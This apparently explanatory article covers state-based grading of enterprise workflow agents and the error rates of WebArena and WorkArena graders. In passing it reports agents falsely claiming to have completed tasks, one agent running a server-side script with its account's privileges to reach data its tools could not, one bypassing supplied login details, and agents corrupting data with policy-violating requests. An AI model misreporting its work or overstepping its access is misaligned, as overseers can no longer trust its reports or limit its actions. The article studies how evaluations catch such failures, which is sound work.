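# Grading enterprise workflow agents by checking the state of a live platform

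## Enterprise agents, their tasks and the evidence a grader can use

An enterprise workflow agent is an AI system that does office tasks in business software, such as filing an IT incident or ordering a laptop. A large language model picks each step and ordinary software carries it out. Developers measure how often an agent succeeds by running it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. After each task, a program called the grader decides whether the agent passed. (Papers also call it a validator, evaluator or verifier.) The grader can check the agent's closing message, the web page, the traffic between browser and server, or the data that the software holds once the agent has stopped. These sources do not always agree, so a benchmark's designers have to consider which one should decide the grade and how much work it takes to use.

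### Records, pages and APIs

A business platform is a database with many rules on top, which people use through menus and forms. ServiceNow runs IT support and other internal services for large companies. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) reports that ServiceNow had over 7,000 customer companies in 2023, including 85% of the Fortune 500. GitLab holds software projects, with their code, issues and members. ERPNext handles enterprise resource planning, which covers invoices, stock, purchase orders and employees. All three keep their data in tables, where each row is a record and each value in a row is a field. An incident in ServiceNow is a record in the incident table, with fields such as the caller, a short description, the impact and the urgency. The caller field holds a pointer to a record in the user table, and the page shows that user's name. Permissions determine who may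 read or change what. Platform state means the records, field values, permissions and settings at a given moment.

The platform's rules matter as much as its tables. Suppose an agent is asked to "Create a high-priority incident for Ana Ruiz, whose laptop will not start." By default, the priority field is read-only, and ServiceNow computes it from impact and urgency. Under the sample rules in ServiceNow's *Define priority lookup rules*, high impact with medium urgency gives a priority of "High", and so does medium impact with high urgency. Either combination is correct, but setting both to high, a tempting mistake, makes the incident "Critical".

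People reach the data through web pages, while programs use an application programming interface (API), a set of addresses that accept structured requests and return structured data. In ServiceNow, a program can create an incident by sending a few lines of text to the address of the incident table, and read the record back from the same address. The web pages contain far more text. Drouin and colleagues measured ServiceNow pages at 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), even after they had stripped out scripts and styling.

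### Three kinds of agent

Web agents act through a browser, clicking and typing as a person would. Tool-use agents choose from a fixed list of operations, such as "create incident". A server usually provides these operations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. Terminal agents get a command line and write their own calls to the platform's API.

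*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at ServiceNow, ran all three kinds of agent on the same tasks with the same language models. One task was to order an iPad Pro from the service catalogue, ServiceNow's internal shop for equipment. The tool-use agent found the iPad, but none of the server's 83 tools could place an order, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed. The web agent reached the catalogue page but got confused by the iframes (pages embedded inside other pages) and never completed the order, after a long and expensive run. The terminal agent garbled the quotation marks in its request and tried addresses that did not exist. It then moved the request into a temporary file, tried other addresses, and placed the order at roughly a tenth of the web agent's cost.

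One order is little evidence of which kind of agent is best, and the first result might have been different if the server had had an ordering tool. The example matters for grading because the three agents leave different things behind. The web agent leaves an open page, so a grader can run a page check, which is a browser script that reads the URL, the page elements (the DOM) or the page's variables. The terminal agent leaves no page. But if all three had succeeded, each would have left the same kind of order in the same ServiceNow tables.

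### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose an agent stops working on the Ana Ruiz task and replies that it has created incident INC0010042 with high priority. Replies are easy to grade because the grader can compare the text with a hardcoded answer, an expected value that the benchmark's author wrote into the task file. If the task were a question, such as how many open incidents Ana Ruiz has, the reply would be what the user wanted. But the user wanted an incident created, and the reply only claims that this happened. The author also couldn't have written down the right incident number in advance, because ServiceNow assigns it when the record is created.

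*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent wrongly claiming success. The agent had to enter a new patient in dental practice software. It reported success and returned a plausible-looking patient record, but the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of the 1234567890 the task specified. The study classifies each run by what the agent reported and by whether an independent check found the outcome valid. The worrying combination is an "invalid success", where the agent reports completion but the result is wrong. With prompts written by experts, Claude Opus 4.6 had invalid successes on 3 of 28 tasks and Kimi K2.5 on 8. A grader that relied on the agents' reports would have passed all eleven runs. These counts are rough, since each agent had only one try per task and newer models may do better.

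The rendered page is better evidence, but it can be ambiguous. A page check can confirm that the browser shows an incident form with Ana Ruiz in the caller field. It may not distinguish a saved form from one that the agent filled in but never submitted. If the company employs two people named Ana Ruiz, the page also does not show which of them the record refers to.

Pages can also be wrong. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on self-hosted consumer websites, each once on the normal site and once with a planted difficulty, such as a "Saved" message for a save that never reached the server. They graded every run on the data in the site's backend. For the six agents that read pages as text, between 54% and 85% of the runs with a planted difficulty that they declared finished had failed, depending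 on the agent. Four of the six declared practically every run finished, so their declarations gave almost no information about whether a run had succeeded.

Because these were traps, the figures don't estimate how often ordinary office software misleads an agent. But with ordinary software too, an agent often bases its reply on the page, so when the reply and the page agree, a grader has only one piece of evidence.

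A network-trace check tests the recorded requests that the agent's browser sent and the replies it received. For the incident, the trace might contain a request with the right caller, impact and urgency, and a reply with HTTP status 200, the code for success. This rules out the possibility that the form was never submitted, but it does not prove that anything changed. In one family of traps, Yin and colleagues returned a success code while leaving the server's data unchanged, and 70% of those runs failed. Bechard and colleagues saw the same problem without a trap. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which it calls impersonation. Their terminal agent found what appeared to be the right address, sent the request and received a 200, but the impersonation never took effect because it depends on cookies in the browser session.

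An agent can also fetch the wrong messages, or do half of what the user wanted, without a single error. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 206 email and calendar tasks. The best agent made 1,170 tool calls, of which 99.7% ran without an observed failure, but it passed only 33.5% of the tasks. Part of the grading relied on a language model's judgement, and some tasks needed tools or test data that the agents did not have. Leaving out those 54 tasks lowered the pass rate to 28.3%, so the missing tools and data do not explain the low pass rate.

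Checking traffic also causes problems in a benchmark that compares kinds of agent. The web form and the API create the same incident through different requests, so a check written for one will reject the other.

The remaining evidence is the stored record. The grader queries the platform's API or database for incidents whose caller is Ana Ruiz's user record, then compares their fields with what the task called for. This is state-based grading, in which success depends on the platform's state regardless of the steps the agent took. An unsubmitted form, a forged "Saved" message and a success code with no saved change behind it all fail, because the query finds no matching record. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark in which several specialised agents share office work, compares database snapshots from before and after a run for a similar reason, to confirm that the agents carried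 out an action and did not merely propose it.

Some of the evidence a grader needs never reaches the database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks whose graders compare the final database with a target state, and 30 of them also need a check of the reply, because the data alone can't show whether the agent told the user what it had to. Refused attempts also leave the data unchanged. If an agent tries something forbidden and the platform rejects it with a 403, the code for a permission error, a check of the final state finds nothing wrong, as *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) points out. Only a log of the agent's actions or requests will show the attempt. For impersonation, the grader has to check who is logged in.

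### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a failed task that the grader marks as done, and a false fail is a completed task that it marks as failed. Here are six ways the Ana Ruiz task could end, each with two grades, one from a grader that relies on the agent's reply and one from a grader that queries the incident table.

| What the agent did | Grade from the reply | Grade from the stored record |
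|---|---|---|
| Filled in the form, never submitted it, replied "created" | False pass | Correct fail |
| Created the right incident, then hit its step limit before replying | False fail | Correct pass |
| Set impact and urgency both to high, replied "high-priority incident created" | False pass | Correct fail, provided the grader checks priority |
| Chose medium impact and high urgency, replied "created" | Correct pass | False fail, if the grader insists on high impact and medium urgency |
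| Did nothing, because a matching incident already existed, and replied "created" | False pass | False pass, unless the grader also looked before the run |
| Created the same incident twice, replied "created" | False pass | False pass, if the grader only asks whether a match exists |

Querying the record removes some errors, but avoiding others depends on the skill of whoever wrote the query. Bechard and colleagues deal with the fifth case by having their graders check the platform before the agent starts as well as after it stops. Their graders missed the sixth case at least once, when an agent that had to create one problem record created two, PRB0040003 and PRB0040004, and passed. The second record is an unrequested change, meaning a change to platform state that the task did not call for.

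False passes overstate an agent's ability, which may lead somebody to use it on real records. False fails are more of a problem for research because they tend to affect one kind of agent more than others. For example, a page check that fails every terminal agent for having no page open will make web agents look better than they are.

### Live platforms and what they cost

To query platform state, a grader needs a live platform, which here means a running instance of the real software rather than a set of saved pages or a simplified imitation. The instance is a sandbox filled with test data, not a company's production system, so a laptop ordered there is not for a real employee.

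Most of the tasks used in work on this kind of grading come from two older benchmarks. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains working copies of several kinds of website, including GitLab, and 812 tasks written from 241 templates. The sites run in Docker containers, which are self-contained software packages that a script can reset. The original graders used a mix of stored answers, page scripts and queries.

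WorkArena, from Drouin and colleagues, covers 33 types of office task on ServiceNow, such as creating an incident or ordering from the catalogue. Each type has many versions, called seeds, with their own records and values, and there are 19,912 seeds in total. The tasks run on free developer instances of the real ServiceNow product.

Bechard and colleagues adapted 330 ServiceNow tasks and 192 GitLab tasks from these two benchmarks, rebuilt the graders to query the running platform, and added 207 tasks of their own on ERPNext, for a total of 729. They call their terminal agent StarShell, and the task set can be called the StarShell benchmark after it.

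Checking the state of a live platform takes much more work than comparing two strings. Someone has to host the software, save a snapshot of its starting state and restore it before every task, so that an incident created in one run doesn't affect the next. Someone also has to write the queries and keep them working when the vendor updates the product. A careful author will also want a scripted reference solution for each task, to prove that the task can be done and that the grader accepts a correct solution. For the ERPNext tasks, professional linguists designed the test data and wrote the goals and database queries, and the team then verified each query by hand on a live instance. Whether that effort is justified depends on how often simpler evidence gives the wrong grade, which probably differs a lot between questions with one fixed answer and tasks that change a record.

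## How WebArena and WorkArena graded agents, and where those checks fail

WebArena and WorkArena both graded agents by comparing some replies with stored answers, checking the contents of some web pages, and looking up stored data for some of the tasks that changed it. Researchers have since reviewed runs on both benchmarks by hand, producing rough figures for how often the original graders wrongly passed or wrongly failed a run.

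### WebArena's checks

Drouin and colleagues, who later ran their own agents on WebArena, counted 411 tasks in which the agent must change content or settings, 325 in which it must provide information and 76 in which it must reach a particular page. For the information tasks, the grader compares the agent's reply with a hardcoded answer in one of three ways.

The strictest check is `exact_match`, which passes a reply only if it is identical to the stored answer. One task asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations in an online shop's history, and only "Samantha Jones" passes.

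With `must_include`, the reply only has to contain the stored text. One task gives the phone number 8015551212 and asks for the customer's name and email address. Any reply that contains both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" passes, whatever else is in it.

The third, `fuzzy_match`, uses a language model, originally GPT-4, to compare the agent's answer with the stored one. In one task, the agent must compare the walking and driving times from AMC Waterfront to Randyland. The stored answers are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min", but "2 hours 58 minutes" should pass as well. GPT-4 is prompted to help a teacher grade a student's answer as correct, incorrect or partially correct, and only "correct" earns the point. Zhou and colleagues needed a language model for 82 tasks. They checked 40 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 39.

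Some information tasks are impossible on purpose. One asks for the shop's contact number, which the site doesn't list. The stored answer is "N/A", and the agent has to reply with something equivalent.

The other two checks cover navigation and changes to the site. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark on the same websites, reuses them under the names `url_match` and `program_html`. `url_match` compares the address of the page where the agent stopped with a stored address. For the task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me", the browser must end on GitLab's list of merge requests (proposed code changes awaiting review), filtered for the user byteblaze.

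`program_html` uses a locator to fetch the relevant content, then checks that content for required text. In one task, the agent must post a question on a forum about "whether I need a car in NYC". The grader works out the address of the newest post from the last page of the agent's run, opens that post, and uses a line of JavaScript to extract the text of the `.submission__inner` element. The agent passes if the address contains "/f/nyc" (the New York forum) and the text contains "a car in NYC".

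Despite its name, this check can bypass the web page. Zhou and colleagues allowed a locator to be a database query, a call to the site's API or a JavaScript selector, depending on what was feasible for the task. They wanted to know whether the site's contents had changed as the user asked, so WebArena's program checks were already aimed at platform state, even when they read it from a page.

### WorkArena's checks

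WorkArena's 33 task types fall into six categories, each with its own kind of check.

| Category | Task types | Instances | What the grader examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms | 5 | 5,000 | Records in the database |
| Service catalogue | 9 | 3,550 | Order requests in the database |
| Lists | 12 | 6,900 | The filtered or sorted list in the browser |
| Knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 | The reply, against a set of acceptable answers |
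| Dashboards | 4 | 1,862 | The reply, for key numbers and labels |
| Menus | 2 | 1,600 | The page reached, or the user logged in |

For a form task, such as creating an incident, the grader queries the database for records the agent created and compares their values with those in the task. For a catalogue order, it checks that the order has the right items, quantities and specifications. This state-based grading covered 14 of the 33 task types and 43% of the instances.

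In a list task, the agent filters a table by one to five conditions or sorts it by up to three columns. A script in the browser then checks that the resulting list meets the conditions. Filtering normally changes what the page displays but not the records, so a database query would have found little.

In the knowledge-base task, the agent is asked for a fact that appears in one of 100 company articles, such as the address of office 456. The stored answer for that example is "42, Pizza street, New York, USA". Drouin and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten alternative versions of each answer, such as "42 Pizza St, New York City, United States of America", and inspected the results. In dashboard tasks, the agent reads a value from a chart, and its reply must contain the right number and label. Of the two menu tasks, one passes if the agent reaches the right application, and the other, impersonation,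 passes if the right user is logged in.

### Correct replies that fail and wrong ones that pass

A WebArena task asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent may well answer in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The stored answer is "Acadia National Park" and the check is `exact_match`, so the agent fails. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) use this case in *AgentRewardBench* to show how the original graders reject correct answers. Miyai and colleagues found that this often happens because a task uses `exact_match` without telling the agent to return only the answer. Using a language model as the grader does not always help, since GPT marked replies wrong over superficial formatting differences in some `fuzzy_match` tasks that had no formatting instructions.

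A format mismatch is a real mistake if the user specified the format, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A program that expects a bare name will break on a sentence. In the Acadia case, the simplest fix is to add a formatting instruction to the task.

`must_include` has the opposite weakness, which is that it can accept wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent can pass a substring check by guessing or by listing every possible answer, and that a negated answer still contains the right words. In the phone number task, "I could not confirm that this is Sean Miller, sean@gmail.com" would pass, and so would a reply that pasted in the entire customer list. If the stored answer were 5, a reply of 15 would contain it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such errors overstate agents' performance on WebArena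 by 5.2%.

The impossible tasks have a similar problem, because an agent that gives up early sends the same reply as one that searched carefully. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 that it could stop if a task seemed impossible, it got 78% of the impossible tasks right. But it also declared 55% of the feasible tasks impossible, so it probably passed some of the impossible ones just because it gave up easily.

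An agent can also pass an information task without using the website. In one map task, the agent must find the addresses of all international airports within 30 km of an art museum in Pittsburgh. Miyai and colleagues saw agents fall back on the model's prior knowledge of airports and still answer correctly. Those answers would satisfy a user, but the benchmark is supposed to measure browsing.

Other tasks have more than one good outcome. One tells the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The stored answer is that the site can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed. Lù and colleagues raise a similar worry about a task that involves finding a listing for a Google Pixel phone on a classified-ads site and making an offer. If the site has two suitable listings and the grader accepts only one,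 an agent can fail by choosing the other.

Stored answers can also go out of date. "Samantha Jones" is the right answer only while the shop's orders stay as they were when the annotators looked. If an earlier task cancels another customer's orders and nobody resets the site, the stored answer may become wrong. Resetting WebArena's containers takes between a few seconds and a minute. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reset the sites before their evaluations but still found at least one task where changes from the preceding run seemed to have carried over.

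A reset does not help if part of the environment stops working. Miyai and colleagues report that searches on WebArena's map site have failed to return locations since April 2025. The stored travel times may still be right, but an agent can no longer look them up there, so failing a map task may not reflect the agent's ability.

### Where page checks go wrong

The forum check depends on a page element named `.submission__inner`. If a new version of the forum software renamed that element, the JavaScript would find nothing and every correct post would fail. WebArena largely avoids this problem by packaging a fixed version of each site. WorkArena is more exposed because it runs on cloud instances of a product that the vendor keeps updating. Drouin and colleagues expected this and wrote reference solutions partly to help find tasks that an update had affected.

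Selectors can fail even on a site that never changes. In *ActionEngine*, Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explores a website in advance and stores selectors for its buttons and menus. On WebArena's shop administration site, some stored selectors didn't trigger the menus they pointed to, and the system had to replace them. These were an agent's selectors, but someone writing a grader's selectors by hand could make the same mistake.

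A page can also look right when the task is unfinished. In the WebArena-Lite audit, an agent asked for a February sales report opened the right form and entered the dates, but stopped before running the report. The grader marked the attempt as a failure, and Gan and colleagues agreed. A page check that read only the date fields would have passed the attempt.

Language models that grade from the page can make this kind of mistake too. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent added the right cereal to the cart but never bought it. A GPT-4o grader concluded that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal, although a query for new orders would have found none.

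Even when a page appears to show a saved record, the grader may be reading the wrong record, such as one for another employee with the same name, or a false confirmation, such as the "Saved" messages that Yin and colleagues planted. Reloading the page before reading it should clear unsaved form entries, but the check would still miss details that the page doesn't display.

The last problem is that some checks need a browser page, which a terminal agent doesn't have. In WorkArena, the checks for twelve list task types and one of the two menu task types depend on what the browser shows. These types have 7,900 instances, or 40% of the benchmark. A terminal agent could retrieve exactly the incidents that a filter should select, in the right order, and the original check would have no list to examine. WebArena's `url_match` has the same limitation. Its forum check is meant to verify stored content,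 but it gets the new post's address from the last page in the agent's browser. If a terminal agent created the post through an API, the check would have no address for finding it.

This check was reasonable in the original benchmarks because Drouin and colleagues were testing whether agents could use a graphical interface, and building a filter in ServiceNow's menus is hard for a web agent. In their experiments, none of the agents passed any of the filter tasks. The check becomes unfair only when web agents are compared with terminal agents.

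### How often the graders were wrong

In the broadest measurement, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by web agents on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts on web agents judged whether each run had succeeded from its screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the environment when the screenshots weren't enough. A second expert independently labelled a set of WebArena runs and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

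Lù and colleagues then compared the original graders with the experts on 1,106 of these runs, keeping the rest for development. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that the experts also judged successful, so low precision means many false passes. Recall is the share of the experts' successes that the grader passed, so low recall means many false fails. WorkArena++ is a set of harder ServiceNow tasks that combine several steps. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

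| Benchmark | Runs | Successes according to experts | Passes by the grader | Passes that experts agreed with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 81 | 64 | 79.0% | 53.8% |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 34 | 34 | 100% | 91.9% |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 24 | 20 | 83.3% | 38.5% |
| All five benchmarks | 1,106 | 295 | 197 | 165 | 83.8% | 55.9% |

On WebArena, the grader failed 55 runs that the experts considered successful and passed 17 that they considered failures. These two kinds of error help explain why Zhu and colleagues found that faulty string matching inflates WebArena scores, while Lù and colleagues found that the scores are too low overall.

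The grader's errors lowered some agents' scores more than others, which changed how the agents ranked. Experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 55.1% of the WebArena tasks, but the grader passed it on only 30.8%. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL, at 33.3% according to the experts and 29.5% according to the grader. GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% according to the experts, well ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the grader gave it 25.6% and ranked it below Qwen2.5-VL.

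WorkArena's grader did very well, but the evidence that its database checks were the reason is weak. There were only 64 runs, the tasks state every required value explicitly, and all the agents used a browser, so a page was always available for the checks that need one. On WorkArena++, which runs on the same platform, the grader missed more than half of the successes. The safer conclusion is that a mixed set of checks can work well on short, clearly specified tasks.

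The WebArena figures have limits too. Lù and colleagues drew up to eight tasks from each combination of website and type of check, so rare combinations count for more in their sample than in the full 812 tasks. Their experts worked mostly from recordings, so an expert who did not open the environment could also have missed a wrong record behind a page that looked right.

Gan and colleagues audited all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a subset of WebArena, using a newer agent based on GPT 5.5. They ran the agent in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on how to do the tasks. After the original grader had scored the runs, reviewers examined every run that it had marked as a fail. They checked the state of the site first where they could, then the screenshots, the results of each action and the final reply. They changed a fail to a pass only if this evidence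 showed that the agent had met the requirements.

The reviewers recovered 47 successes across the four settings. This raised the success rate by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points per setting.

| Setting | Passes by the grader | Passes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guidance | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps, no guidance | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 |

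Some of these agents had given a correct answer in a format that the grader rejected. Others had changed the site correctly, but the final rule did not detect the change. Others had done the work but ended the run incorrectly. For example, one agent correctly found that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and 24 minutes, but then sent its final command in an invalid format. Although it eventually exited properly, the run was recorded as an execution error.

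The corrections also change what the experiment seems to show. Under the original grades, the agent without guidance passed fewer tasks when it had more steps, dropping from 49 to 43. After the review, the two counts are nearly equal, at 58 and 57. At 15 steps, guidance appeared to make no difference under the original grades, but the review added three more successes to one of the two conditions, with or without guidance, than to the other. These differences are all uncertain because Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting.

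They reviewed only the failures, so the audit could raise scores but not lower them, and it gives no estimate of false passes. If all 192 of the grader's passes were correct, the grader passed 80% of the 239 successes, compared with 54% in the study by Lù and colleagues. The gap may come from the choice of tasks, how different models phrase their replies, or the later audit's strict standard of proof.

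Some researchers now correct the grades by hand. Zhong and colleagues tested their agent, ActionEngine, against Claude Code and AgentOccam on 655 WebArena tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model. They then reviewed the tasks that WebArena's grader had marked as failed. They counted an answer as successful if it was objectively correct and had failed only because of its formatting or because it differed from the stored reference. They kept the original grade for subjective tasks. After this review, the success rates were 91.2% for ActionEngine, 82.7% for Claude Code and 56.8% for AgentOccam.

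The same criteria applied to all three agents, so comparing them is reasonably fair. The 91.2% score is not comparable with a score from the unmodified grader in another paper. The review in the WebArena-Lite audit changed one agent's score by almost exactly as much as ActionEngine's 8.5-point lead over Claude Code.

Miyai and colleagues estimated how high a score the original WebArena grader allows. Among 684 tasks, excluding those on the map site, they found 229 that three agents had all failed. Of these, 134 had a fault in the benchmark itself. In 75 the fault was in the annotation, such as ambiguous instructions, and in 59 it was in how the grader evaluated the answer. They concluded that scores would level off at around 80%. If that is right, the manual review probably raised ActionEngine's 91.2% score considerably. The true number of faulty tasks may be higher than 134, because Miyai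 and colleagues didn't examine tasks that at least one agent had passed.

### The case for the simpler checks

String comparisons and page checks are still worth using despite these errors. A string comparison takes little compute, a few lines of code and no privileged access. Researchers can repeat it on saved replies even after the platform has gone. A database query needs a running instance at the moment the agent stops, and an account with permission to read the relevant tables. Many page checks need no extra permissions because they can run in the agent's own browser session.

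The main way to avoid both stored answers and privileged access is to have a language model judge the whole run. Lù and colleagues tested 12 such judges, and none reached 70% precision across the five benchmarks, compared with 83.8% for the original rule-based graders. However, the judges recognised more of the real successes, so the best choice depends on which error matters more. The rule-based graders are safer for training an agent on its successful runs, because a false pass trains it to repeat a mistake.

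Many of the faults are also easy to fix. In WebChoreArena, Miyai and colleagues kept WebArena's types of check but rewrote the instructions, adding lines such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words" where they wanted an exact match. They needed a language model to compare answers in only 24 of 532 tasks. They reviewed the model's grades for three agents and agreed with 70 of 72, and both disagreements were over abbreviated product names. WebArena Verified is an attempt to repair the original benchmark, and *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes it as a release with audited tasks and reference answers.

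These repairs help with questions, but they can't expose an agent's false claim to have changed a record, or give the grader a page to check when the agent works in a terminal. A database query doesn't fix an ambiguous instruction, and it still leads to the wrong grade if the expected value is wrong. More than half of the faults that Miyai and colleagues found were annotation errors of this sort.

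## Preparing a live platform that can be reset

A database query can grade an agent fairly only if the benchmark's author knows what the database held when the agent started. If the task is to create an incident for Ana Ruiz and an earlier run left one behind, the next agent may pass without doing anything. So before writing any graders, the author has to build a copy of the platform with known contents and a way to restore them before every task.

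### Building the starting state

The first step in installation is to fix the software version. For GitLab or ERPNext, this usually means running the same Docker image every time. Otherwise, an upgrade between two experiments can rename a field or move a form, and every agent's score on the affected tasks then drops. The drop is easy to see if the same agent runs before and after the upgrade, but if one agent runs before it and another after it, the second will just look worse. The tools an agent uses can change as well, so Bechard and colleagues recorded the exact version of every MCP server in their study.

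The empty platform then needs test data. Privacy rules usually prevent benchmark authors from using a real company's records, so they invent some. *EntWorld* (2026), a sandbox of six business applications, generates its starting records with a program that follows the database structure and business logic of open-source products such as EspoCRM. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company that *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on, supplies GitLab and three other services as Docker images with the data already inside, so users don't have to run an import that might fail halfway.

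Thin data makes tasks too easy, because an agent that picks the first Ana in the list will always be right if there is only one. Inconsistent data can make a task impossible, for example if the caller named in the task has no user record. Every agent will fail an impossible task, but they may all fail a very hard one too, so the author can't distinguish the two from the scores alone.

The agent and the grader should have separate accounts. The grader's account must be able to read every table the grader checks. Some platforms return no records, instead of an error, when an account lacks permission to read a table, and the grader would then mark correct work as failed. The agent's account should have the rights that an employee doing the task would have. If it has too few, the agent fails because the platform refuses its correct requests.

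An agent with too many privileges can take routes that no ordinary employee could. On 12 ServiceNow tasks where none of the 83 tools could reach the data, Bechard and colleagues' tool-use agent created a script that ran on the server with the privileges of the agent's account. They recommend accounts limited to a role, and read-only access for tasks that only involve looking something up. But one role won't suit every task, because ten of their ServiceNow tasks ask the agent to impersonate another user, which an ordinary employee's account can't do.

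### Saving the snapshot and restoring it

Once the data and accounts are ready, the author saves the snapshot. It often has to include more than the database. GitLab keeps code repositories on disk, for example, and many platforms have separate search indexes, caches and uploaded files. If the reset script restores only the database, a search may still return a project that no longer exists.

Leftover records can cause false fails as well as false passes, for example on a task that asks how many incidents there are. Failed runs also leave unwanted changes. Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *EnterpriseOps-Gym* that agents often attempted requests that were impossible or against policy, and corrupted data by doing so. The StarShell benchmark's graders check the platform before each run, so they can catch an existing matching record, but probably not a user account that an earlier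 agent deactivated.

One way to find state left over from earlier tasks is to run the same tasks in a different order. If the results change much more than they do between runs in the same order, state is probably carrying over between tasks.

The agent's own files need a reset as well. A terminal agent can write notes to disk, and notes from one task may help with the next. Bechard and colleagues tested this by letting an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep a folder of notes while they reset everything else. Its overall success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1%, and its average cost on ServiceNow fell by 43.7%. They went through the tasks only once, in a fixed order, so the exact gains are uncertain. But if the people running a benchmark forget to clear the folder, they could give terminal agents a similar advantage.

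Restoring a snapshot resets the data but not the current date. Suppose a task asks how many incidents Ana Ruiz opened in the past 30 days, and the answer was 4 when the task author saved the snapshot. Two months later, the restored records are identical but the answer is 0. If the grader still checks for 4, it will fail every agent that answers correctly. Scores will decline gradually over several weeks, but only on tasks involving dates. The author can avoid this by naming specific dates in the task, setting the platform's clock to the snapshot date, or having the grader compute the answer during each run.

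Login sessions expire by the same clock. If the author logs the agent in before saving the snapshot, the session may have expired by the time of the experiment. A web agent will then start on a login page, and a terminal agent will get a redirect to that page instead of data. Restoring the snapshot first and logging in afterwards is safer. Expired sessions tend to produce clusters of failures in which the agent makes no progress from its first step. But the agent can also cause login redirects itself. Bechard and colleagues saw them when their agent bypassed the login details that the test program supplied, so someone should read a few of the logs before blaming the platform.

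### Keeping parallel runs apart

Resets can add days to an evaluation. Bechard and colleagues' main comparison tested three kinds of agent with four language models on 729 tasks, for a total of 8,748 runs, each with its own reset. If each reset took one minute, as the slowest WebArena resets do, the resets alone would take about six days when done one after another. The terminal agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53 seconds per task, so a one-minute reset would more than double its time per run.

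Tasks that run at the same time can't safely share a platform. Suppose two agents are logged in to the ServiceNow catalogue as the same employee. One puts an iPad in the cart while the other adds a laptop, and whichever checks out first orders both. The grader fails that order because it contains an extra item, and the other agent finds an empty cart. Separate user accounts would give each agent its own cart, but one agent could still close incidents that another is counting. Resetting the platform after one task would also erase the work of every agent still running.

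Each parallel run therefore needs its own copy of the platform. *WebArena Verified* (Gontier, Younis and colleagues) runs WebArena's sites in short-lived, isolated containers, with at most four tasks at a time. But too many copies on one machine can slow the platform down and make requests time out. The StarShell study cut off any command that ran for more than 30 seconds, so an overloaded server could have made a correct request end in an error.

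Both problems produce the same pattern in the scores. The success rate falls as more runs happen in parallel, and tasks that failed in a batch succeed when rerun alone.

### A vendor instance, a container or a replica

How much of this an author can control depends mostly on where the platform comes from. Drouin and colleagues built WorkArena on free ServiceNow instances, called Personal Developer Instances, which are very realistic. But ServiceNow controls the version and the clock, and resetting is crude. According to Packt's *Instance administration operations*, a full reset, called a zBoot, returns an instance to its original configuration and destroys all the work in it. Someone would then have to reload the test data, which is hardly practical before every task.

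The usual alternative is a clean-up script that deletes whatever the task was supposed to create. It works well when the agent does roughly what the script's author expected, but it will miss a record the agent created in the wrong table or a setting the agent changed along the way.

A container running the real software, like WebArena's GitLab site, avoids most of these problems. Its frozen version becomes less realistic as the product is updated, but for comparing agents, that is a smaller problem than a platform that changes during the comparison.

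The main limit is that the software has to be available to install. GitLab and ERPNext have versions that anyone can install. ServiceNow is normally a cloud service. In *ServiceNow available in Docker Container(s) for Demo Purposes*, a 2019 thread on the company's forum, Van Bos wrote that he could find no software to download. Bechard and colleagues did build a containerised ServiceNow environment, but they work for ServiceNow.

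The third option is to build a replica. EnterpriseOps-Gym simulates eight areas of office work, including HR, IT and customer service, with 164 database tables and 512 tools that run in containers. Every task file specifies whether to reset the database between runs. The dataset card, Hugging Face's *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, lists 1,150 tasks, but its table of domains adds up to 1,115 and the main downloadable set contains only 649, so anyone who reports a score should state which set they used.

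Garg, Caples and colleagues, in *REAL* (2025), built replicas of 11 consumer websites, including Amazon, Gmail and Airbnb, with 112 tasks. They kept the data, dates and time zones constant, logged the agent in beforehand and removed the CAPTCHAs. Each site keeps its state in the browser's local storage, so agents in separate browsers can't change each other's carts, and visiting `/clear` resets the site. The researchers can also slow a site down or make it return errors, which they couldn't do on the real sites.

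Replicas also make it possible to cover many products at once. AutomationBench, which *StarHarness* (2026) uses for 100 finance workflows, simulates 47 business applications.

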